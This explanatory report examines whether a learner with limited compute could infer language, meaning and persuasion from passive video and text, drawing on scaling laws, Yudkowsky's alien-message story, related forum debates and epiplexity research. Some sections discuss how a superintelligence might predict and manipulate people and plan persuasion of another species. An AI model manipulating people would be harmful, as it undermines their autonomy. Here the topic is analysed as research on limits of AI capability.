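# Whether a learner with limited computing power could infer human language and persuasion from video and text

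## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Passive language learning is the acquisition of a language by a learner that watches, listens or reads but never takes part in a conversation. Children do not learn this way, because they point, babble, ask questions and get answers. Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, come much closer, because most of their training consists of predicting text that people wrote for other people. The question is whether a learner with only video and text could work out how people speak, what they mean and how to change their minds. Since every real learner has limited computing power, the question is also how much of this it could still do within that limit.

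In this report, passive data means recordings or text that the learner can process but cannot influence or ask questions about. A film of a mother naming a dog for her child is passive data for anyone who watches it, whereas the child could have influenced what the mother said next, for instance by pointing at a cat.

### Form, meaning and persuasion

The question bundles together three skills that a learner might acquire to very different degrees.

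Form is the part of language that appears directly on a page or in a recording: sounds, spelling, words and the grammar that combines them. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) defines form as any observable realization of language, from marks on paper to movements of the mouth or hands. A learner that knows the form of English can continue an English sentence plausibly and tell a grammatical sentence from a jumbled one.

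Meaning ties those forms to something outside language. Bender and Koller define it as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intent that a speaker can use e to convey. Understanding means recovering i from e. "Open the window!" concerns an actual window, and a listener who has never connected the word "window" to any such object is missing part of its meaning, however well they can use it in a sentence. Grounding is the usual name for this connection between words and the things, events or experiences they refer to. Intent also goes beyond what a dictionary records. When a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the listener has to work out that they are being asked to tuck a hand inside their coat.

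Persuasion is the use of language to change what someone thinks. It draws on form, meaning and social understanding, which here means guessing what the other person believes, wants and will resist. Persuasion is fairly easy to measure. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had people rate their agreement with political statements on a percentage-point scale after a conversation with a language model, and compared their average with that of a control group who had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two averages. If the first group averages 60 and the control group 50, the effect is 10 percentage points.

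Cognitive scientists draw a related but slightly different distinction. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Blank and Tenenbaum (2023) separate formal competence, the knowledge of linguistic rules and patterns, from functional competence, the ability to understand and use language in the world. They found the models of that time surprisingly good at the first and uneven at the second. Word meaning involves both. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) classes it as formal competence, together with sounds and syntax. There is a case for that, since a learner can tell from text alone that "coconut" behaves more like "mango" than like "telegraph". But picking a coconut out of a pile of objects also requires connecting the word to the world, which is closer to functional competence.

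### Two limits on a passive learner

A passive learner can fail because the data do not contain the answer, or because the data contain it but extracting it takes more computing power than the learner has. People often confuse these two problems and then use arguments about one to settle the other.

Bender and Koller's best-known thought experiment concerns missing information. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, exchange messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and, over time, learns to predict one speaker's replies. It then cuts the cable and takes that speaker's place. It manages small talk well, but when the remaining islander is chased by a bear and asks how to turn some sticks into a weapon, it cannot help because it does not know what sticks or bears are. Since the octopus is hyper-intelligent by design,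 a lack of intelligence cannot explain its failure. Bender and Koller argue that the messages never contained the link between words and the things they refer to.

Researchers disagree about whether text really lacks that link, and *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) surveys the replies. Piantadosi and Hill argue that meaning arises from how a system's internal states relate to one another. If so, a model trained on text can capture important parts of it. Merrill and colleagues found that the assertions in a text are enough for a learner to emulate meaning if the language meets a strong condition of semantic transparency. If the same expression can take different values in different contexts, as "I" and "here" do in English, emulation can become uncomputable, meaning that no program could do it in general, however long it ran. The octopus argument also concerns form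 alone, but the question here includes video, which can show the coconut while somebody names it.

The limit on computation is different because it can keep a learner from finding what the data determine. For example, a recording of an encrypted phone call, together with the method of encryption, determines the conversation, because in practice only one key will turn the noise back into speech. But a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and for a good cipher nobody knows a method much better than trying them, so an eavesdropper with an ordinary computer can't tell the call from noise. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) builds a theory on this dependence on the observer, and uses "epiplexity" to mean the structure that a learner with a given amount of computing power can extract. At the other extreme, the decoders in the thought experiment *That Alien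 Message* have so much time to think that computation hardly constrains them.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A larger computer will not help if the information is absent, and the learner needs other data or a chance to ask. If the information is present but takes too much computation to extract, then more computation, a better method, or the same content in a more convenient form may be enough.

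### Pretraining, loss and scaling laws

A language model processes data as tokens, which software produces by cutting text into words or pieces of words and speech into short units of sound. The model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model predicts each next token in a huge body of data, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters after each batch of predictions to reduce the errors. Any later training is called post-training, and it turns the pretrained model into an assistant or a specialized model.

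Loss is the average error of the model's predictions, and lower is better. The error for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the error is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred.

A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates loss, or a test score, to the amount of computation, the amount of data or the size of the model. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on web text. They found that when computation was the limiting factor and they allocated it well, loss was proportional to computation raised to the power −0.050. At that rate, ten times the computation lowers the loss by only about 11 percent, and halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times the computation.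 The curve was regular over many orders of magnitude, though they note that it has to flatten before the loss reaches zero.

Loss is an average over every token, so a model can lower it by getting better at spelling, at football results or at guessing what a speaker wants. A scaling law for loss therefore does not directly measure any of these skills.

### What training costs

The unit of cost is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. For the standard kind of language model, a simple rule gives the total:

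training cost in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Kaplan and colleagues explain why training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. To make a prediction, the model multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Llama 3 405B, a model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. On 15 trillion tokens the rule gives

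6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

Meta's own paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), reports matching figures of 15.6 trillion tokens and 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Trying every key to the encrypted call, at one operation per key, would still take as much computation as nine trillion such training runs.

The rule needs two adjustments. Some models, known as mixtures of experts, use only part of their parameters for any one token. For these models, the rule counts only the active parameters, as *ÜberWeb* (2026) does. The rule also leaves out computation that grows with the length of the passage the model processes at once. Kaplan and colleagues could neglect this computation because their passages were short, but it can become large for long video.

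### An hour of speech as video, sound and text

Since cost is proportional to tokens, it matters a great deal in what form the learner meets a conversation.

An hour of uncompressed video at a modest resolution (1280 by 720 pixels, 24 bits per pixel, 30 frames a second) takes up about 300 gigabytes. An hour of speech-quality audio, at 16,000 samples a second and two bytes per sample, takes up about 115 megabytes. *RadioTalk* (Beeferman, Brannon and Roy, 2019) contains 2.8 billion words from 284,000 hours of American talk radio, or about 9,900 words an hour. The averages in *The Spotify Podcast Dataset* (2020) imply a slightly higher rate for podcasts, about 10,900 words an hour. At about six bytes per word, the transcript of an hour of talk takes up about 60 kilobytes, roughly a five-millionth of the size of the video.

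No model takes in raw pixels at that rate, so tokens are the fairer comparison. Ye, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Which Speech Representation Better Matches Text-Native Reasoning?*, counted 3.32 text tokens per second in transcripts of read speech, while a common way of cutting up the sound itself produces 50 tokens a second. For video, Google puts a one-hour lecture at about 1.08 million tokens in its Gemini models, and that is after discarding all but one frame per second. Those rates describe what users feed to a finished model. Suppose a learner the size of Llama 3 405B trained on the same material at the same rates:

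| One hour of speech | Raw size | Tokens | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video with sound | 300 GB | 1,080,000 | 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP |
| Sound alone | 115 MB | 180,000 | 4.4 × 10^17 FLOP |
| Transcript | 60 KB | 12,000 | 2.9 × 10^16 FLOP |

The same words take about 90 times as many tokens to process from video as from text. A budget of 15 trillion tokens therefore covers about 1.25 billion hours of transcribed talk or 14 million hours of video. The factor depends on the video's resolution. Google also gives a low-resolution rate of about 100 tokens a second, which would reduce it to 30.

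The extra tokens in video carry information about faces, gestures, tone of voice and the objects under discussion. The octopus lacked this information, and most of it is missing from the transcript. The transcript's small token count also somewhat understates the computation needed to learn from speech, because somebody has already found the words in the sound for the learner. Beeferman and colleagues used a speech recognizer trained on human transcriptions, and it still got about 13 percent of the words wrong.

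### Why a finished assistant is weak evidence

Current chatbots write fluent English, seem to understand requests and can argue a case, all after learning from text, but they can't settle the whole question because no current frontier model (one of the most capable systems available) learned from passive data only. After pretraining, Meta's engineers put Llama 3 through several rounds of post-training, using written examples of instructions and good answers, and human judgements of which answers were better. Other developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts and the training procedure strengthens whatever scored well. The learner is then acting and getting a response, which the question rules out.

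Post-training can make a large difference to persuasion, the skill that matters most here. Hackenburg and colleagues compared two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that they believed were equal in scale and differed only in post-training. One was 3.5 percentage points more persuasive than the other. They estimate that a tenfold increase in pretraining computation adds about 1.6 points.

This does not show that post-training created the skill, since it may only have drawn out what the model learned in pretraining. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes the pretrained model as having rich knowledge of language but not yet tending to follow instructions. Such a model can fail a test by continuing the question instead of answering it, so its failure may understate what it learned from passive data. An assistant's success may still overstate what the assistant learned from that data.

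Human help also enters the pretraining data. Meta's team filtered web pages with classifiers, some of them trained on an earlier chat model's labels for whether a page was good enough. The team also chose the data mixture, with about a quarter of the tokens from mathematics and reasoning. The data are still passive, because the model being trained could not influence them, but they are not a random sample of what people write.

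### Four questions for each case

The evidence on passive learning comes from sources as different as a toddler's head camera and a debate with a champion. We can compare them using four questions.

- What was the learner given? This covers the recordings or text, and also any selection, labels, transcripts or post-training that people supplied along the way.
- What did it cost? Where the sources allow, the answer is in FLOP; otherwise, hours of recording or numbers of tokens give a rough idea.
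- What did it learn? Form, meaning and persuasion need separate answers, and a good score on one is weak evidence for the others.
- What did it miss, and was the information absent from the data or only too expensive to extract? Experiments seldom settle this outright, but a failure that shrinks steadily as computation grows points to expense, and one that stays put until somebody adds a new kind of data points to absence.

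## A thought experiment about decoding aliens from a few frames

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, wrote the short story *That Alien Message* (2008) to argue that people badly underestimate how much a good enough reasoner could learn from a little data. His characters have very few observations but almost unlimited time to think. Starting from a raw signal, they work out physics, then language, and finally how to persuade.

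### From flickering stars to a plan of persuasion

The story takes place on an Earth where one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One day the stars begin to change brightness, one star each second, by a factor of exactly 256 up or down. Astronomers write down each change as a bit. After about a month and a half the flickering stops, and they have

32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits.

That is half a megabyte, about the size of a modest photograph.

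No key comes with the message, so people start by looking for repetition. The first two blocks of 32 bits differ in only 7 places, where unrelated blocks would differ in about 16. The sequence also nearly repeats itself after 16,384 bits, or 512 blocks. A picture read out row by row would produce both patterns, so they arrange the blocks in a grid of 512 columns and 256 rows. But neighbouring blocks are more alike across the grid than down it, which suggests that it isn't an ordinary flat picture. After years of work, two theories remain: that the grid is a projection of objects in five-dimensional space, or that it is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to a fixed rule. Researchers show the first 32 rows to students who have never seen the message and test how well the students' models predict the other 224, to guard against theories that merely fit the data after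 the fact.

Ten years later a second frame arrives. Its first 128 bits rule out the automaton theory, because they match small movements of the objects in the five-dimensional space. The third frame shows how those movements speed up or slow down, and physicists have to revise their laws of motion. The fourth adds little, and later frames look much as the physicists' theory predicts.

People begin to understand the language only after thousands of years, when they realize that some of the objects are using some tentacles to move other objects and the rest to make signs. The senders are trying to teach their audience to say "rock". They teach slowly, which suggests that they are not very bright. Evolutionary psychologists work out how such creatures might have evolved, use that to guess how they think, and plan how to persuade them. A million years later, the senders explain how to signal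 back.

The frames are passive data, since nobody on Earth can influence them in that time. But they are unusually helpful, because the senders know they have an audience and want it to understand, so they show the rock and make the sign together. Bender and Koller's octopus never got that link between word and thing from its cable, and recordings of ordinary conversation contain it only occasionally.

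Before two-way contact, the humans have only a plan and a guess at the senders' psychology. They do the persuading during an exchange that lasts thirty of the senders' minutes, while also studying how the senders think. So even in a story about how much can be inferred from little data, the humans don't persuade the senders using recordings alone.

### The theoretical limit

Yudkowsky had met people who objected that there is a limit to how much you can learn from finite data. He agrees, but thinks the limit is far above anything his fictional physicists achieve. He says each additional bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability.

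Suppose there are eight equally likely rules for the flickering. Four predict that the next star will brighten, and four predict that it won't. Seeing whether it brightens provides one bit and eliminates four rules. If each later bit also splits the remaining rules evenly, the second leaves two and the third leaves one. Three bits can therefore single out one rule among eight, and twenty bits can single out one among a million.

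An uneven split teaches less on average. If the rules that predict "bright" hold a share p of the probability, a bright star turns up with probability p and eliminates 1 − p, while a dim one turns up with probability 1 − p and eliminates p. The expected loss is

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

This reaches its maximum of one half when p is one half. At p = 0.9 it is only 0.18, and if every surviving rule predicts the same bit, seeing that bit eliminates none of them. That is why a repetitive message carries no more information than its compressed version, as Yudkowsky acknowledges. He also grants that a bit carries no information about anything it is uncorrelated with.

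Solomonoff induction extends this bookkeeping to every hypothesis a computer could express. Each hypothesis is a program that might have produced the data. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2^−n, so each extra bit halves its weight. The method discards programs whose output contradicts the observations and predicts the next bit from the combined weight of the rest. A law written in 500 bits starts with a weight of 2^−500, and about 500 well-chosen bits of evidence can offset that low starting weight.

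In a later online discussion of the story, one participant credited Yudkowsky with an estimate that the laws of physics take about 500 bits to specify. If that is roughly right, a single frame contains about 8,000 times that many bits, so the physicists in the story could use the data very inefficiently and still have enough.

No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, because it would have to run infinitely many programs, some of which never finish, and no general method can tell which ones those are. Solomonoff induction is therefore an upper limit on what a learner can infer, and a learner with a finite computing budget will fall short of it.

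### How much thinking the story assumes

Ten years is about 316 million seconds, so the civilization has 75 seconds for each bit of a frame, with its best minds all working in parallel. Yudkowsky doesn't say how many of them there are, but a million would give each frame ten million researcher-years, or 2.4 per bit.

Comparing this with a language model requires a guess about how much computation a brain does. A round figure is 10^15 operations a second, though estimates differ by orders of magnitude. If that figure is right, the civilization performs about 3 × 10^29 operations on each half-megabyte frame, enough for some 8,000 training runs of Llama 3 405B. Meta processed 15.6 trillion tokens in just one such run.

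The imbalance is even larger over the whole story. Half a billion years pass on Earth during three of the senders' days, so one of their seconds lasts about 1,900 human years. Frames arrive on Earth ten years apart, which means the senders transmit about 190 per second of their own time. The million years before the senders explain how to reply amount to less than nine minutes of alien video. Only nine people are awake on Earth for most of the remaining time, but over half a billion years that still adds up to 4.5 billion person-years of work.

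Data is scarce in the story, and computation is nearly unlimited. A language model is in almost the opposite position, with trillions of tokens to learn from and, at the size of Llama 3 405B, about 2.4 trillion operations for each. The story can therefore support a claim about what a recording contains, but it is poor evidence about what a learner with limited computing power would learn from it.

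### Three frames of a falling apple

In his boldest claim, Yudkowsky imagines a Bayesian superintelligence, a vastly capable reasoner that updates its probabilities correctly on all evidence, watching our own world through a webcam. He writes that it would have general relativity "under direct consideration" by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might rank the theory below Newton's mechanics. A single frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass.

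It takes at least three positions to calculate an acceleration. At thirty frames a second, an apple released from rest in the first frame drops about 5 millimetres by the second and another 16 by the third. The difference of 11 millimetres gives the acceleration. The dispute is about how much theory that number, along with anything else visible in the frames, can support.

*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal, argues that a few frames would reveal very little. He reads Yudkowsky as saying that Newtonian gravity would be near the top of the list of hypotheses after three frames, and that relativity would already look fairly likely after one picture of an apple and one of grass. He grants that the first image rules out a huge number of possible worlds, and that two views of a slightly rotated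 apple might reveal solid objects in three dimensions. But the returns diminish quickly, and once a learner knows that the apple accelerates steadily, the 21st frame adds almost nothing to the first twenty.

The bigger problem is that the same frames fit many theories. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. In Newton's theory, all masses also attract one another, but the attraction between two apples is too weak to see, so a video of them falling side by side without moving together seems to count against the theory. For two 100-gram apples half a metre apart, the attraction is about 2.7 × 10^−12 newtons, billions of times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze. In ten seconds it would shift each apple by about a nanometre. (titotal's figure is roughly ten times smaller because of an arithmetic slip, which doesn't affect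 his point.)

Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a special balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind. A webcam would not capture such an experiment by chance. A learner with only the webcam footage would have to imagine an unseen body some 10^25 times heavier than the apple, when simpler explanations fit just as well. Relativity would be even harder to infer, because the evidence that favoured it over Newton's theory came from Mercury's orbit and from starlight passing close to the Sun. At the end, titotal reveals that both of his example pictures are computer graphics, made with software that contains neither theory of gravity.

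The most direct reply from titotal's critics is that Yudkowsky only said the right hypothesis would be considered. A superintelligence could consider millions of hypotheses, including relativity at a very low probability. Anticipating this reply, titotal writes that a monkey at a typewriter could also produce Newton's equations, and that what matters is whether the frames yield usable knowledge. He seems right about language, at least, because a learner can't hold a conversation if the correct translation of a sentence is one of a million candidates and it has no way to pick it out.

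A better reply came from a commenter who pointed out that Newton's and Einstein's theories predict practically the same fall, so the video can't be grounds for preferring Newton's, and that relativity may be about as simple when both start from first principles. titotal answered that Newton's law needs far fewer symbols, and that anyone programming a falling apple would use neither theory, just a constant downward force. The commenter replied that titotal was confusing laws that are short to state with laws that are easy to compute. Einstein's equation fits on one line, even though solving it numerically takes a lot of work.

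Solomonoff induction weights hypotheses only by program length, so the commenter has a point about the ideal reasoner. But any learner that people could actually build must also take into account how much computation a hypothesis requires, so titotal's objection still applies to it. The two ended up fairly close in their views. titotal conceded that relativity is a natural step for someone who already knows the physics Einstein knew, which three pictures don't provide, and the commenter declined to defend the three-frame claim.

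Another participant wanted to settle the matter by counting bits. The laws of physics might take less than a kilobyte to write down, while a few images contain a couple of megabytes. But a learner also needs what a critic called bridge rules, which connect the laws to the pixels by specifying that there is a camera on a planet with apples. The critic expected these rules to be much longer than the laws. An ideal reasoner might then settle on a false physics that is more complicated but needs shorter bridge rules. The proponent thought a megabyte of bridge rules might be enough, but admitted that he had not done the calculation.

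In language, linking words to meanings is a large part of the problem, because nothing about a rock determines what people call it. Matching 10,000 words to 10,000 meanings that the learner already has takes log₂(10,000!) ≈ 118,000 bits. That is more than 200 times the supposed size of physics, but only about 15 kilobytes. A learner with thousands of hours of video is therefore unlikely to run short of data, though it is less clear how much of that data helps show which word goes with which thing.

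### Can a learner start from nothing?

Two weeks after titotal's essay, a different objection appeared on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate took place. In *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* (2023), a pseudonymous computer scientist is willing to assume that three frames contain enough information to discover gravity, but doubts that any superintelligence could extract it.

The essay distinguishes the "maximum inference", everything that follows from the data, from what a learner can work out in practice. If someone has three siblings and tells you the sex of two, no amount of intelligence will reveal the sex of the third. In the travelling salesman problem, as with the encrypted phone call, the answer follows from the data but is hard to compute. A map determines the shortest round trip through a set of cities, but with just 20 cities there are about 6 × 10^16 routes to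 compare.

On this view, learning also has an order, because each new inference uses concepts the learner already has. Nobody masters exponentiation before multiplication, for example. A system can skip steps only if somebody has built the results into it. Researchers call such built-in leanings inductive bias. The author counts them as knowledge, which has to come from somewhere, and so considers a superintelligence that knows nothing about the world a contradiction.

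This is plausible, but it isn't a proof. The author admits that nobody has defined "discover gravity" precisely enough to count the steps, and accepts that the number could be small. The travelling salesman problem also shows how well shortcuts can work, since practical programs find routes within a few percent of the shortest for millions of cities. A language learner can usually tolerate an error of that size.

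Commenters pointed out that humans seem to learn from far less data than machines. One noted that the human genome holds less than a gigabyte, which would limit how much evolution could have built in. The author replied that DNA does nothing without a living cell and a mother's body, so the true limit may be higher. Either way, evolution gives a child a head start, and a machine has to get the equivalent from its designers or its data.

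The objection is stronger against the webcam example than against the story, because Yudkowsky's civilization starts with geometry, calculus, cryptography and evolutionary theory. He stresses that Riemann had worked out his geometry before Einstein needed it. Similarly, a learner that already knew one human language would start on a second with a lot of relevant knowledge, even without a dictionary.

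### Two attempts to decode a message

In June 2022 a LessWrong user set up a small test of whether reasoners with limited resources "really stand a chance". *Contest an alien message* gave readers two weeks to describe the process behind an unexplained file of 2,095 64-bit numbers, and they did it in two days. One participant recognized a standard computer format for decimal numbers, and others noticed that many numbers came with their negatives or were half of an earlier one.

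The rule takes two numbers x and y from a queue and adds xy + 1, x − y and y − x to the end. If either number is larger than 2 in absolute value, it adds x/2 instead. The winning program started from 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5 and reproduced the file exactly.

The organizer counted this in favour of intelligence but, in *Alien message contest solution* (2022), also judged the puzzle too easy. The number format was familiar, and the file recorded every step of the process, whereas a real observer would see only a few measurements from a much larger system. Another user then posted *Challenge* (2022), which contained the output of a program that was similar in length but took nearly ten minutes to run, and expected people to find it extremely hard. The two programs are about equally simple by Solomonoff's measure, but the second is harder to infer because of the computation it does to produce its output.

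In a larger trial in May 2023, a European Space Agency (ESA) spacecraft orbiting Mars transmitted a message that was intended to be meaningful, as part of an art project by Daniela de Paulis. According to ESA's *Alien signal decoded* (2024), a community of 5,000 volunteers took ten days to extract the message from the radio data, and a father and daughter deciphered it after a year. It was a simple image of five amino acids.

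Green Bank Observatory's *When aliens call who will answer the phone* explains that what the imaginary extraterrestrials meant by those amino acids is still an open question. This is partly deliberate, because de Paulis wanted the message to invite several interpretations. Still, recovering the image did not tell the solvers what it was intended to mean, even though they shared a species, a chemistry and a habit of drawing pictures with the people who composed it.

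### Predicting people well enough to persuade them

The last step in the story depends on anticipating how other minds will respond. Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that there are limits to this which no amount of intelligence can remove. Their argument comes from chaos theory, the study of systems in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. If an initial error ε grows as ε·e^(λt), where λ is the rate of growth, it reaches an unacceptable size Δ at time

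T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/ε).

Better measurement extends a forecast only a little. If errors double every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely adds about ten days. After about ten days, weather simulations do worse than a guess based on the local historical record.

Single neurons and small networks of neurons can also behave chaotically. Heninger and Johnson say whether the whole brain does is an open question, but they think some important aspects of human behaviour are probably inherently unpredictable. That would make it harder for a superintelligence to manipulate a person precisely and over a long period.

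Several commenters answered that you can control a system without forecasting it far ahead. A good pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can reach it, and people cope with the weather by preparing for whatever comes. One added that a chaotic system is easy to steer because small pushes have large effects. Another agreed, but said that whoever is steering has to keep measuring and correcting. A third said that ordinary people already manipulate each other quite well.

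That proviso matters for a learner that only watches recordings, because it can't test a push and see what happens. It can once it starts talking to someone, since each answer shows how the last argument was received. Persuasion also doesn't always require a forecast of one person's behaviour. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact course is not, and the persuasive effect that Hackenburg and colleagues measure is an average over many people. A persuader can do well on that measure by knowing which arguments tend to work, and it might learn this from recordings of other people's arguments.

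## What a learner with limited computing power can extract from data

A large collection of English text can be copied and the copy encrypted with a random 128-bit key. A common kind of cipher turns the key into a long stream of random-looking bits and flips every bit of the text that lines up with a 1 in the stream. Anyone with the key can undo this in seconds, so the encrypted copy contains the same sentences as the original.

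A reasoner with unlimited computation can easily break the encryption by trying every key and keeping the one that produces English. English is so predictable that a character, which takes up eight bits in an ordinary file, carries only about 1.5 bits of information. Each encrypted character therefore provides about 6.5 bits of evidence about the key, and 20 characters are usually enough to identify it.

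As with the encrypted phone call, a learner with ordinary computing power cannot decrypt the text, because there are far too many keys to try. A file compressor that shrinks the plain text to less than half its size would not shrink the encrypted copy. A language model trained on the encrypted copy would predict the next character no better than chance.

The usual measures of information do not capture this difference. Shannon entropy is the average surprise in data from a known source, and Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. Neither depends on how long decoding takes, so by either measure encryption adds at most the 128 bits of the key and a short description of the cipher.

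### Separating structure from noise

Finzi and colleagues introduced epiplexity in January 2026 to measure what a learner with limited computing power can extract from a dataset. They build on an older principle that the best explanation of a dataset is the one that gives the shortest total description. The description has two parts: a program that assigns a probability to every possible dataset, and a code that identifies the actual dataset given those probabilities. An outcome with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits to encode, so the code is shorter when the program gives the actual dataset a higher probability.

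What they add is a time limit, T. A program is eligible only if it can compute a probability, or produce a sample, within T steps. For data X, let P* be the eligible program that minimizes

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E is an average over the data that the source might produce. The length of P* is the epiplexity, S_T(X). The expected length of the code, E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], is the time-bounded entropy, H_T(X), which is the part that stays unpredictable to a learner with that budget.

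A million coin flips have a million bits of time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can give every sequence the same probability. A file that alternates 0 and 1 has almost none of either. English has a lot of both, since a program that predicts it well has to contain spelling, grammar and many facts, and still can't predict exactly what people will write next.

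Encrypted text, like a series of coin flips, has almost no structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for programs whose running time grows only polynomially, n bits from a secure random-bit generator have a time-bounded entropy of nearly n and a nearly constant epiplexity. An efficient program that compressed the bits could also distinguish them from truly random ones, which is impossible if the generator is secure. The same argument applies to English encrypted with such bits. It assumes that secure generators exist, an assumption that is standard in cryptography but unproven.

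The time limit applies to the finished program, not to the search for it. If the key is fixed, a program that contains those 128 bits can decrypt the file quickly, so strictly speaking the encrypted corpus has as much structure as the plain one. The theorem avoids this problem by averaging over random keys, which fits the case of an eavesdropper who doesn't know the key in advance. A real learner also has to use computation to search for the program. In their experiments, Finzi and colleagues come closer to accounting for this by counting the computation used in training.

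### Measuring structure from a training run

Nobody can search through all programs, so the experiments use neural networks. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens and then using it to predict a dataset of M tokens takes about 6ND + 2NM FLOP, which must fit within the compute budget.

Finzi and colleagues estimate how much a network has learned from the information that entered it during training. The space needed to write out every parameter would greatly overstate what a large network had learned from a small dataset. Their quick method takes the loss on each batch when the model first processed it, subtracts the final model's loss on the same batch, and adds up the differences. On a graph, this is the area between the loss curve and its final level.

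Suppose the loss falls in a straight line from 10 bits per token to 4 over a million tokens and then stays there. The triangle's area is ½ × 6 × 1,000,000 = 3 million bits, so the model has absorbed about 375 kilobytes of structure. The area is zero for encrypted text, because the loss never falls, and tiny for the alternating file, because the loss drops almost at once.

This estimate is heuristic because the subtraction doesn't give a guaranteed upper limit on the length of the model's description, and a program of the estimated length might not run within the budget. A more rigorous method uses two models, a teacher that learns from the real data and a student that learns from text the teacher generates. At each step, the description only has to encode how the teacher's predictions differ from the student's. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures this difference as the average number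 of extra bits needed to encode the teacher's output with the student's probabilities. If the teacher gives two words equal probability and the student gives them probabilities of 75% and 25%, the divergence is 0.21 bits. The sum of the divergences over training is approximately the length of a code for rebuilding the student.

The teacher–student method typically takes two to ten times as long as the quick method. The quick estimates tend to be several times larger, but the two methods rank datasets by amount of structure in mostly the same order.

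### Simple rules can leave a lot to learn

Finzi and colleagues tested whether a model can learn anything complex from data generated by a simple process. They used cellular automata, which are rows of cells that switch on and off. A fixed rule determines each cell's next state from only its own state and those of its two neighbours. The models saw a row of 64 cells and had to predict it 48 steps later.

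Three rules of the same length gave very different results. Rule 15 produces a repeating pattern, which the models learned quickly, leaving little epiplexity or entropy. With rule 30 the loss didn't improve at all, so the output was practically noise to the models. With rule 54 the loss kept falling slowly as computation increased, and the models learned a lot of structure. Rule 54 produces small patterns that travel along the row and collide in regular ways, so a learner can predict a good deal by learning how they behave.

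Up to a point, limited computation can force a learner to discover concepts that a more powerful one could do without. In another experiment with rule 54, models had to predict the row 64 steps ahead. Some predicted it directly, while others wrote out intermediate rows, four steps at a time. With a small budget, direct prediction worked better, and its epiplexity grew as the budget increased. Past a certain threshold, the step-by-step models suddenly did better and the measured epiplexity dropped, probably because they had found the rule itself and could run it. Finzi and colleagues expect this drop in epiplexity to be rare with natural data, where the brute-force solution would be something like simulating physics.

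Hidden causes have a similar effect. The author of a murder mystery can choose the culprit first and then write the clues, but a model predicting the culprit's name on the last page has to work backwards from the clues. Finzi and colleagues built two small versions of this problem. In one, they ran rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells, hid up to five of the starting cells and had models predict the outcome. The models predicted it as well as was possible, but the computation they needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as it would if they were trying every combination of values for those cells.

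In the other version, which was much easier, models read sequences of 512 symbols along with a table showing how likely each of eight symbols was to follow another. When part of the table was missing, the models learned to estimate the missing probabilities from the sequence, which the process that generated the data never had to do. Epiplexity was highest when the models had only part of the table, because they then needed both to read probabilities from the table and to estimate the missing ones.

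Conversation also has hidden causes. A speaker usually knows what they want before they speak, but anyone predicting their next sentence has to infer it. Predicting dialogue well may therefore require modeling intentions that the dialogue never states. The two experiments show why this could take little computation or a prohibitive amount, depending on how the words relate to the intention.

The order of the data also matters. In chess, working out the final position from the moves is routine, but reconstructing the moves from the position is harder. Finzi and colleagues trained models of up to 160 million parameters on about 5 billion characters of chess records, with the final position either after the moves or before them. Putting the position first made the data harder to predict but gave the models more structure to learn, except at small compute budgets, where there was no difference.

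They then trained a 10-million-parameter model of each kind on 50,000 examples of two new tasks. The models solved hard chess puzzles about equally well, but the model that had seen the position first was clearly better at judging which side was ahead and by how much. That model had done worse on its original prediction task, so a low training loss isn't a reliable sign that a model has learned more.

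### Text compared with images and video

Finzi and colleagues compared 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small greyscale images, with a compute budget of 6 × 10^18 FLOP. Text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess and then images. The images contained the most information in total, but more than 99 percent of it was unpredictable detail such as the exact brightness of each pixel.

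They also derived a formula for larger datasets from published scaling laws. If the part of the loss due to limited data falls as (D₀/D)^β, then an arbitrarily large network can extract about

S = β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × M^(1−β)

from a dataset of M tokens. A small β means that the model is still improving slowly after a huge amount of data, so it has more left to absorb. For a trillion tokens, their constants give the following estimates, here converted to gigabytes:

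| Data | Structure | Unpredictable remainder | Structure as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 11 GB | 333 GB | 3.3% |
| Images of 32 × 32 pixels | 0.6 GB | 416 GB | 0.15% |
| Images compressed to 32 × 32 codes | 1.7 GB | 600 GB | 0.3% |
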